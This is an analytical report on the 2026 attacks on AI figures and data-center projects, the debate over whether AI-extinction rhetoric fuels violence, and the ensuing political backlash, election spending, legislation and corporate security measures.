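Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, said that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious people looking for purpose, even if nobody calls for violence (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Her example was a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, urges activists to see extinction as close. Weiss-Blatt said Elmore never advocated violence but was "raising the stakes about doom".

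Critics had made the same charge months earlier about Sam Kirchner, the missing co-founder of Stop AI. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* described statements in which he treated almost any action as justifiable because he believed OpenAI would "kill everyone and every living thing on earth".

Good evidence supports this explanation in the Altman case, since Daniel Moreno-Gama had apparently written about his fear of extinction. In December 2025, an account linked to him posted on PauseAI's public forum, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The post proves little by itself, because campaigners write similar things before a march, but it does show that he connected the danger with a need to act.

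It is less clear whether other people's warnings changed him or whether he looked for people who already agreed with him. Stop AI says he also joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm "yes", and he stopped posting. The group has an obvious interest in telling this story, but if it is true, he was already thinking about violence when he joined and did not get the idea from the forum.

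Fear of extinction is too common to predict violence. In a YouGov poll, 22% of Americans, equivalent to more than 50 million adults, agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone, while one man faces charges of attacking an AI executive. Still, a belief can be essential to one person's motive even if millions of others hold it peacefully.

### What the safety groups replied

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and says that Moreno-Gama joined no campaigns and attended no events. It also discloses that a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might need them. This awkward admission makes the rest of the statement a little more believable.

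PauseAI argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would become "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone" rather than stay silent. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". They may be right, but nobody can count the attacks that a protest group prevented. Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's forum for two years, and if the charges are true, that did not stop him from carrying out an attack.

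Other groups condemned the attack just as bluntly. On the day it happened, Anthony Aguirre, CEO of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Some of these people had opposed violence before April, rather than only condemning the attacks afterward. When OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025, PauseAI US publicly condemned threats of violence, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, is by a safety advocate who had phoned AI companies to warn their security teams about Kirchner. People who secretly approved of violence would have had little reason to warn its likely targets.

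Some people in AI safety accepted part of the criticism. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, told the Washington Post that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

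The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* he defended saying so. But he told his own side to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He sees "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a claim about cause and effect, but calling the builders mass murderers as a moral accusation that can make them targets. He also thought PauseAI risked inflaming the situation by describing itself as the peaceful path.

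His distinction is useful, though a frightened reader can infer the second statement from the first without help. American law instead treats speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A warning that a technology may kill everyone in ten years falls far short of that standard, so Krishnan's use of "incite" makes sense only as a moral charge.

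A moral rule against saying that a technology threatens humanity, on the grounds that a listener might turn violent, would also forbid warnings about real threats. Lubrano, the scholar of anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

Some of the violent talk came from people who did not share the fear of AI. The AI critic Gary Marcus said an investor had called for violence against him. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, reported that an X account called "John Doomer" had responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the firebombing. Two journalists linked the account to Build American AI, a group backed by a pro-AI super PAC. There is no sign that Moreno-Gama saw the account, but it shows that anonymous posts are an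 unreliable basis for judging a movement.

### Would a high risk of extinction justify violence?

Several people on X told safety advocates that if they really believed their warnings, they should support violence. On this reasoning, extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so even a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than an attacker would take.

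Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is perhaps the best-known person warning that AI could cause human extinction, denies that an attack would reduce that risk. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he argues that every executive and researcher is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it had been buying. If 5% of AI research stopped, deaths from AI would not fall by 5%, because the remaining researchers would reach the same point slightly later.

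*You can't trust violence* lists several ways an attack could also do harm: critics could use it to discredit the movement, governments to justify a crackdown on dissent, and officials might start treating AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder.

Suppose an attack raised humanity's chance of survival by one in a million by slowing one company, but lowered it by one in 100,000 by making a treaty less likely. With 8 billion lives at stake, the first effect would save 8,000 lives on average and the second would lose 80,000. Higher stakes would increase both numbers, but the loss would still be ten times larger. So someone certain of extinction has no better argument for violence than someone who thinks it fairly unlikely, unless violence reduces the risk overall.

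The numbers are invented, and a determined person could invent others. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives, or to prove that he meant what he said, rather than expect to stop AI by removing one man. The second motive fits the line in Moreno-Gama's document about leading by example. But intimidation would work only if it frightened developers in every country that can build advanced AI, including developers whose governments protect them.

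The evidence that violence damages a cause is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often, but they studied movements for independence or a change of regime, not for a law about technology. According to one commenter's summary, a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues covered experiments in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests. Nonviolence raised support for the protesters' cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while violence had no clear effect, with an estimate of −0.04 and a 95% range of −0.19 to 0.12. But those experiments concerned protests, and a firebomb at a family's home would presumably repel more people than a riot.

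Arguing only that violence is ineffective also sounds as if murder would be fine if it worked. Mowshowitz says violence would be immoral even if it were effective, and that people stress its ineffectiveness because that point is less obvious. Yudkowsky has referred readers to an older essay in which he argues that people are bad at judging when a good end justifies a terrible act, because their reasoning tends to favor what they already want. On this view, someone who concludes that he must kill to save the world should first suspect his own reasoning. Most moral traditions simply forbid private citizens to kill people over a disputed prediction.

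Critics often reply that Yudkowsky has called for force too. In a 2023 Time article, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international ban. He answers that people can learn what a law requires and avoid its penalties, whereas nobody can predict or avoid an attacker acting alone. One reader asked what should happen if lawmakers refuse to act. That is a hard question under a dictatorship, but most Americans want AI slowed down, and they can vote. People who reject the airstrikes as reckless can still see that proposing a treaty is different from throwing a firebomb.

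So believing that the risk is high does not commit anyone to violence. This answers the charge that peaceful advocates are hypocrites. It doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt, because someone in a mental health crisis may act on the belief without following the argument.

### Did the companies make the anger themselves?

When Krishnan blamed doomers, X users replied that AI executives had often predicted disaster themselves. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* made the same case at length. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk said in 2014, "We are summoning the demon."

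Executives have also predicted mass unemployment. Angelo noted Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Angelo thought such statements might help justify the companies' valuations while feeding the backlash. In *Eat your words*, the technology writer Om Malik called the result a "self-inflicted messaging crisis" (Malik, 2026).

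Platformer also criticized OpenAI for lobbying against laws that would have given the public more control. It argued that people are less likely to turn to violence if they think they can rein in a company by voting, so a company that fights regulation makes the anger worse. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but the quotations and the lobbying are matters of record.

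There is some evidence that an executive's words reached Moreno-Gama. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reported that his manifesto cited Amodei's forecast that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners could arrive as early as 2026, and that he referred to Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The FBI's affidavit quotes only a few lines of the manifesto, and RealClearMarkets may have been describing one of his online essays instead. If the report is right, at least part of what alarmed him came from the head of an AI company, so it makes little sense to blame only the industry's critics.

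The companies can answer that they believed what they said. An executive who thinks his product might be catastrophic has a duty to say so. But many people find this position hard to accept because he also chose to keep building it. Altman's usual defense is that the benefits will be enormous and that AI should not be left to one company or person.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to object to frightening talk, because it was part of a rival's image. In the same week as Lehane's interview, Platformer reported on a memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear". Lehane may still sincerely think dire predictions are dangerous.

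This explanation accounts better for the public's hostility than for the attack. The executives had been making these predictions for a decade, and millions of people had heard them. The predictions may help explain why Moreno-Gama picked Altman, who was famous for both building AI and warning about it.

### Altman's blog post and the New Yorker profile

Altman suggested that journalism may have put him in danger. On the afternoon of April 10, he published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and their baby, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. "Words have power too," he wrote, and he mentioned an "incendiary article" about him from a few days earlier. Someone had told him that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He wrote that he had brushed this aside, but was now awake in the middle of the night, angry, and thinking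 he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

The article was Ronan Farrow's New Yorker profile "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. It drew on conversations with more than 100 people, including Altman.

Much of the post was conciliatory. Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", that society needed new policies to get through a difficult economic transition, and that the most important decisions about the future should not be left to a few AI labs. He compared the struggle to control advanced AI to the "ring of power" in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts whoever wants it. He admitted that he had mishandled a conflict with OpenAI's previous board and apologized to people he had hurt. He ended by calling for calmer rhetoric and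 tactics and "fewer explosions in fewer homes".

Altman later took back "incendiary" in a post on X, calling it a "bad word choice" and saying he had written it on a hard day, The Decoder reported in *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. This corrected his tone more than a factual claim, since he had never said outright that the article caused the attack. However, The Decoder wrote that he believed the two were connected, and NonZero Newsletter said he had suggested a causal link. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) attributed the link to Altman, but in his earlier post "great anxiety" was part of a warning someone else had given him.

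The dates make it very unlikely that the profile gave Moreno-Gama the idea. Prosecutors say he had been planning for weeks, and his forum post about taking action came four months before the profile appeared. He might have read the profile just before the attack and become more determined, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

Mowshowitz also doubted that the profile mattered. He guessed that the trigger was anxiety about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find serious flaws in old software. But Anthropic announced Mythos in the week of the attack, which is also too late to explain why the suspect left Texas if prosecutors are right about the planning.

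Even a clear link would not have made the profile irresponsible. A reporter who investigates one of the most powerful people in technology can't leave out accurate, relevant facts because a stranger might react violently. Publishing details that help an attacker find someone is different. Mowshowitz reported that the San Francisco Standard printed Altman's address and a photograph of his house while covering the gunfire of April 12. That information added very little to the story and created an obvious risk.

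Lehane's remarks in Angelo's article were about people who make extreme predictions, not journalists. If journalists can be responsible for what readers do after reading a true article, then people who publish true warnings about extinction can be responsible too, including Altman, who published one in 2015.

### Were the attackers modern Luddites?

The economic explanation is that new technology threatens people's livelihoods faster than governments protect them, and some people turn to violence as a result. This explanation has little to do with anyone's rhetoric. Aleksandar Tomic, the economist who compared the attacks with the unrest of the late 19th century, told Fortune (2026) that the government would have to respond to mass layoffs as it once did with Social Security, perhaps by separating health insurance from employment.

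A more common comparison is with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They signed letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. Lubrano told Goldman that the Luddites "were not against technology" but against introducing it without regard for the people whose lives it disrupted, and that they turned to violence after nobody listened.

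Historians largely agree with him about the Luddites' aims. Knitters in Nottinghamshire had used stocking frames for generations, and they mostly broke the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods. Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers had spent years asking Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted the machines replacing them, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. E. P. Thompson saw the violence partly as a response to that failure. The finishers' experience resembles that of residents who speak at hearings for months and lose, as in Martindale-Brightwood.

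The Luddites were organized. They went out at night in bands, sometimes more than a hundred strong, and neighbors protected them from the authorities. They had definite demands on wages and working practices, and some employers gave in. One man allegedly carried out the firebombing, and the parts of his document that prosecutors have released contain no demand that an employer or council could grant. The closest Luddite parallel is the murder of William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner whom a small group shot in April 1812, but this was an exception, since the Luddites mostly attacked property.

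The state's response was also far harsher. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Most working men could not vote then, and trade unions were illegal. Opponents of AI today can vote, sue, strike and join a protest group, and in Festus they removed half the council in one evening. Unanswered grievances may still lead to violence, but it is much harder to argue now than in 1811 that people have no other way to be heard.

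The comparison also fits poorly with what is known about Moreno-Gama. He is not reported to have lost a job to AI or feared losing one. In *'Existential risk'*, a news article on the backlash, Weiss-Blatt said that Moreno-Gama was radicalized by talk of existential risk, not by AI's effects on employment or the environment. Mass layoffs had not yet happened either. Angelo cited a survey of 6,000 executives in which the great majority had seen little effect from AI on their operations, and American employers added 178,000 jobs that March.

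Economic anger may better explain why strangers applauded the attack. Comments on Instagram and TikTok included "He's not scared enough" and "FREE THAT MAN HE DID NOTHING WRONG". Mowshowitz found these more alarming than anything in AI safety circles, and thought they came from members of the general public whose reasons were unrelated to extinction. They reminded him of the reaction to the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. If he is right, the people who cheered the attack had different complaints from the man accused of it. But comment sections attract the angriest people, and nobody has surveyed the commenters about their reasons.

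### Does any explanation fit both attacks?

Fear of extinction fits the Altman case best but has little obvious connection with the shooting at Gibson's door. As Yudkowsky argues, keeping a data center out of one state does nothing to prevent extinction, because developers can build it elsewhere. Someone terrified of superintelligence could still have chosen Gibson as a target without reasoning that through. But the note mentioned only data centers, and residents' known objections to the project were mostly local. *You can't trust violence* also treated the Indianapolis motive as unclear.

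Gibson had made no predictions about AI wiping out jobs or humanity, so the companies' statements could have contributed in his case only indirectly, by making people hostile to anything connected with AI. Journalism is an even less likely cause. Local reporters told readers that Gibson supported the project, but he had said so himself in front of a room full of opponents.

Economic grievance fits the Indianapolis shooting better, as long as it covers more than job losses. People in Martindale-Brightwood objected to subsidizing a rich company that would leave them with noise and higher bills. Like the Luddites, they were complaining about who pays and who benefits. But nobody there was about to lose work to Metrobloks' building, and the shooter may not have been one of the residents who complained.

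Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Post that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against public officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. That tolerance may well have made both attacks more likely, but it would also make violence over abortion or health insurance more likely, and it doesn't explain why anyone was angry about AI.

An arrest in Indianapolis could quickly settle some of this. The first explanation would apply to both attacks if the shooter had written about extinction, but if the shooter lived beside the old drive-in, the two cases would have even less in common than they seem to now.

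## How did politicians and companies respond?

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told the Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that "people just feel like they're under siege." He was describing a public grievance, but Entrepreneur's summary placed the line where it was easy to misread as an excuse for the attacks.

A few weeks later, Hawley (2026) explained the grievance at length in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. He began with the Festus voters who removed council members over a data center, and wrote that Washington should listen to people who feel they are "being handed the bill for Big Tech's dystopian future". He also mentioned the graduates who booed. Both groups objected lawfully, and the op-ed does not mention the firebombing or the shooting.

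Hawley complained about household bills, jobs, children and who makes the decisions. In a February interview with the magazine Compact, he said constituents constantly asked him whether data centers would sharply raise their electricity bills, take their water or give them cancer. He argued that work gives people the independence a citizen needs, so replacing jobs with a basic income would make the problem worse. He also cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The op-ed presents much of the parents' account as fact, but OpenAI denies responsibility.

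The last complaint probably best explains the word "siege". Hawley wrote that the question behind all these disputes was "who gets to set the rules", and that a country governed by experts is not a republic. People in Festus had asked their questions at a public meeting, but officials who trusted the developer outvoted them.

Senator Josh Hawley does not want to stop AI, which he calls a tool that can do good or ill. He would accept data centers that supply their own power and protect local water. He also sees an opening for his party, and *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), published by his office, quotes him telling Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and the party of workers, families and small towns.

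### Allies with different remedies

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agree with Hawley that the industry has moved ahead without public consent. In the New York Times article that the Miami Herald reprinted, Sanders said there had been "minimal, minimal discussion" in Congress, and Bannon complained of a lack of transparency and accountability.

Their remedies differ. In October 2025, Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. That December, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers. Hawley would let companies build them if they paid their own way. Michael Grayston, the evangelical pastor in Austin, began campaigning after an AI companion damaged a friend's marriage. He wants "common-sense regulation," which could leave data centers unaffected.

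Such a coalition may find it easiest to agree on a temporary halt to data centers, because each member can hope to get something different in exchange for lifting it. Those differing goals would also make the coalition hard to hold together once serious bargaining began.

Voters in both parties oppose local data centers, but their representatives in Congress are divided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. In a CBS exit poll, 62% of Republican voters opposed a data center in their community, so many of them must have disagreed with their own representative.

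### The case for building quickly

The Trump administration wants rapid construction for economic and military reasons. A White House spokesperson, Davis Ingle, told the Times that its policy was to "sustain American A.I. dominance" to protect national security and keep the economy ahead of its rivals. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the view that rules that varied by state would slow companies down.

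This is a reasonable argument for having data centers somewhere in the country, but it gives a particular town little reason to accept one. In August Trump made a local argument, posting that a community should refuse data centers only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor". But a town with a bad tax deal may gain little from a data center.

Trump and Hawley are closer on electricity. In a proclamation in early 2026, Trump said that technology companies "must pay for the full cost" of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. They differ mainly on enforcement, where Hawley wants "binding legal requirements, not hollow promises".

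### The main bills

Hawley sponsored most of the bills in this table. The Ratepayer Protection Act came from Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican.

| Federal bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bar AI companion chatbots for minors; create criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm | The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 22–0 in April; it was awaiting a floor vote in June, with no later vote found |
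| GRID Act | Require data centers to supply their own power | Introduced; no vote found |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Prevent consumers and small businesses from having to pay for grid upgrades that data centers need | Failed to pass before the midterms |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Require companies to disclose layoffs related to AI | Introduced; no vote found |

Husted's bill covered grid upgrades but would have done little about the price of electricity. Hawley's GRID Act would address both, since a data center with its own power supply would not compete with other customers for electricity. But many data centers would probably burn gas, which could raise gas prices instead.

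The jobs bill would provide information but wouldn't protect jobs, and employers would still decide which layoffs to call AI-related. The GUARD Act has the most support, but companies would have to check everyone's age to keep minors out, so adults would also have to hand over personal information.

Any bill not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help proposals with Democratic cosponsors, though Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship.

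States may act sooner. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Mansoor (2026) reported in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the Democrats elected governor in Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums on new data centers. They had not taken office by early December. Because zoning is mostly local, a governor may need the legislature's help to keep that promise.

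### What the AI industry spent

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on an election but cannot coordinate that spending with a candidate. Most of the money came from two rival networks:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.
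- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic is a major backer.

In the spring, the Times and Entrepreneur wrote that the industry was putting "hundreds of millions" into the midterms. The $79 million figure is far lower, even though it includes Public First's spending in favor of regulation. It leaves out state races and groups that don't disclose their donors, so the true total was higher. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is the source of another common figure, $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

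The biggest fight between the two networks was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future therefore defeated a prominent opponent without getting a friendlier winner.

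Leading the Future then became cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, with $34 million still available. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed a change of tactics among AI super PACs to bipartisan hostility. The network eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where it could achieve a high success rate without changing any result.

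Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. Leading the Future spent $590,000 on Aaron Flint, who conceded in Montana, and Public First spent $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost in Florida. The results look more like a bad year for Republicans in general than a backlash against only the industry's favorites, since Public First's Republicans also did poorly.

### Where AI was an issue

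Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. In some races, candidates or outside groups plainly made AI or data centers an issue:

| Race | How AI or data centers came up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Rival AI networks spent about $23 million for and against Bores | Bores lost to Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Annie Andrews (D) called Darline Graham (R) "Data Center Darline"; AI-linked groups spent $4.8 million supporting Graham | Andrews won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
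| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown (D) called Husted (R) "the face of data centers in Ohio" | Brown won by about five points |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa (D) promised to halt new data center approvals | Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott (R) |

In Ohio, some of the evidence comes from the losing Republican side. According to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), an August memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Republican strategists had no reason to exaggerate how well Brown's strategy was working in a private memo.

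Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the subject. *The AI Election* put spending on these ads at about $60 million by some estimates, while Newsweek reported $140 million for anti-data center ads alone. Spending on anti-data center ads should not exceed the total for the broader category, so neither figure is reliable enough to compare with the industry's spending.

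The ads are good evidence that Democrats expected the subject to help them, and weaker evidence that it did. Tech Oversight called it "decisive" that more than 130 campaigns had independently chosen the same message, but campaigns share consultants and polling and copy whatever seems to be working.

Voters gave the clearest verdict in local ballots. Lundry, who built a tracker for them, counted 47 measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings for data centers with about 80% of the vote, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The side that wanted restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects but did not mention data centers.

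Support for restrictions on data centers averaged 79% in votes on a specific project, but only 51% when a measure changed a general procedure. Only about 260,000 people voted on these measures, and many lived in places where opponents had already organized, so they don't represent the whole country. Still, these votes are more direct evidence of opinion on data centers than votes for Brown or Hinojosa, which people could have cast for many other reasons.

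### Was it a data center election?

Exit polls differed widely on whether data centers affected people's votes for candidates. NBC found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter called AI data centers crucial. A survey by TrueDot.ai in late October found that 3% considered data centers the most important issue.

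Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question. TrueDot randomly split its respondents and asked half of them how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. People tend to say an issue had some influence when a pollster asks how much it mattered. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that doesn't explain a 24-point gap between two random halves.

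Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on the high exit poll figures. Lundry called the vote an "affordability election", in which data centers were the part of the cost of living that voters could see and vote against. His interpretation fits the polls better. In NBC's poll, 90% named government corruption as a crucial or major factor and 89% named the cost of living, both far ahead of data centers. The two interpretations overlap, because a voter angry about a data center's effect on power bills is worried about the cost of living.

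Voters with firm views on data centers often stayed with their party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most people who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted predominantly Republican.

Newsweek made the stronger claim, based on its scorecard, that the members of Congress most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 were boosters, but this is weak evidence without the share of boosters among Republicans who won, many of whom were probably boosters too. Newsweek also reported that two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters and gave this as 60%, when two of five is 40%. It seems to have counted Graham as a third booster because of the industry money behind her.

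Some claims about individual races are also later interpretation. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) pointed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District as a sign of data centers' influence. The issue may have helped Democrats there, but one upset isn't enough to separate its effect from everything else that hurt Republicans that year. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026), who opposes data center subsidies, nevertheless listed high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory. A better test would compare the swing in districts that had data center disputes with the swing in similar districts that had none.

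### What companies promised and said

Several companies promised to pay more of their electricity costs. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and Anthropic made a similar promise in February. In March, some of the largest technology companies signed a White House pledge to supply or pay for the power they need. These promises address what residents ask about most, but a company that pays its own costs can still push up the market price of electricity.

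Executives also began to admit how unpopular they were. By August, Altman was telling Time, "Clearly, people hate data centers — right now, at least" (Tangermann, 2026, *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*). In October he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in August that the industry faced "a crisis of trust", and that he did not think executives' warnings about AI were the main cause.

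Some executives changed their message, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was still promising that AI would free people from having to work. People who fear losing their jobs are unlikely to find that reassuring without knowing where their income would come from.

### Security and the monitoring of activists

In September, The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The article relied mainly on an August job posting and a 2025 podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. The posting was for an intelligence specialist to investigate global threats, with a salary of up to $230,000, and it listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime. On the podcast, one of the managers said the goal was to move from reacting to incidents to "proactive and predictive and preventative" work.

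The Prospect called this a "pre-crime" approach, though none of its quotations from Anthropic's staff include that phrase. Trying to spot threats early is ordinary work for a security team. The word "activism" is harder to defend. A company may need to know that a protest will block a hotel entrance, but it can learn that without investigating the organizers. The posting does not make clear whether Anthropic's monitoring would extend to them.

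Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect, but in July it told the Wall Street Journal that it tracked "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several people who were later involved in incidents reported to police. This suggests that the process identified some of the right people, though it doesn't show how many harmless people the company also tracked.

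Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* presented a civil liberties objection from a legal expert, who warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel pressure to report too many people, knowing that some "shouldn't be targeted". The First Amendment restrains the police, who may start an investigation because a company has given them a name, but it does not stop the company from watching its critics.

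In a case reported in August, Anthropic told San Francisco police that a man had written to Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking. Few companies would ignore such a message, especially that year. But Anthropic refused to show police the conversation, citing its own policy, so officers could not judge whether he had meant it.

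Police forces were also watching critics of AI. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) relayed a Wired report that agencies were looking for "anti-tech violent extremism" and treated the monitoring of AI data centers as suspicious. Someone photographing a data center might be planning sabotage or collecting evidence for a zoning hearing. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* described a police bulletin that pointed to rising hostility on social media and warned of destructive action offline.

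### Which responses came from the attacks?

Most of these responses began before the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* shows that by January Hawley was campaigning on electricity bills, layoffs and chatbots, and had opposed Senator Ted Cruz's efforts to block state AI rules. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The promises to pay for power came between January and March. Anthropic was also watching protests before the attacks, since the security managers' example of rerouting an executive dates from 2024.

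The November results are also hard to trace to the attacks. The ads against Graham and Husted were about living costs and favors to corporations. Opposition to local data centers rose between March and July, but new power bills and disputes in other towns are more likely to have caused this than two crimes that opponents of data centers had condemned.

Altman's blog post on April 10 responded directly to the firebombing. His remarks in August and October followed months of bad polls and local defeats, which explain those remarks better than the firebombing does.

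Executive security is the area most likely to change permanently. The list of names that Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying gave companies besides OpenAI an immediate reason to protect their staff. The lobby incident and the alleged threat to employees' children gave Anthropic further reasons that month. The intelligence job it advertised four months later may have been a response to any of these events or part of an expansion it had already planned.
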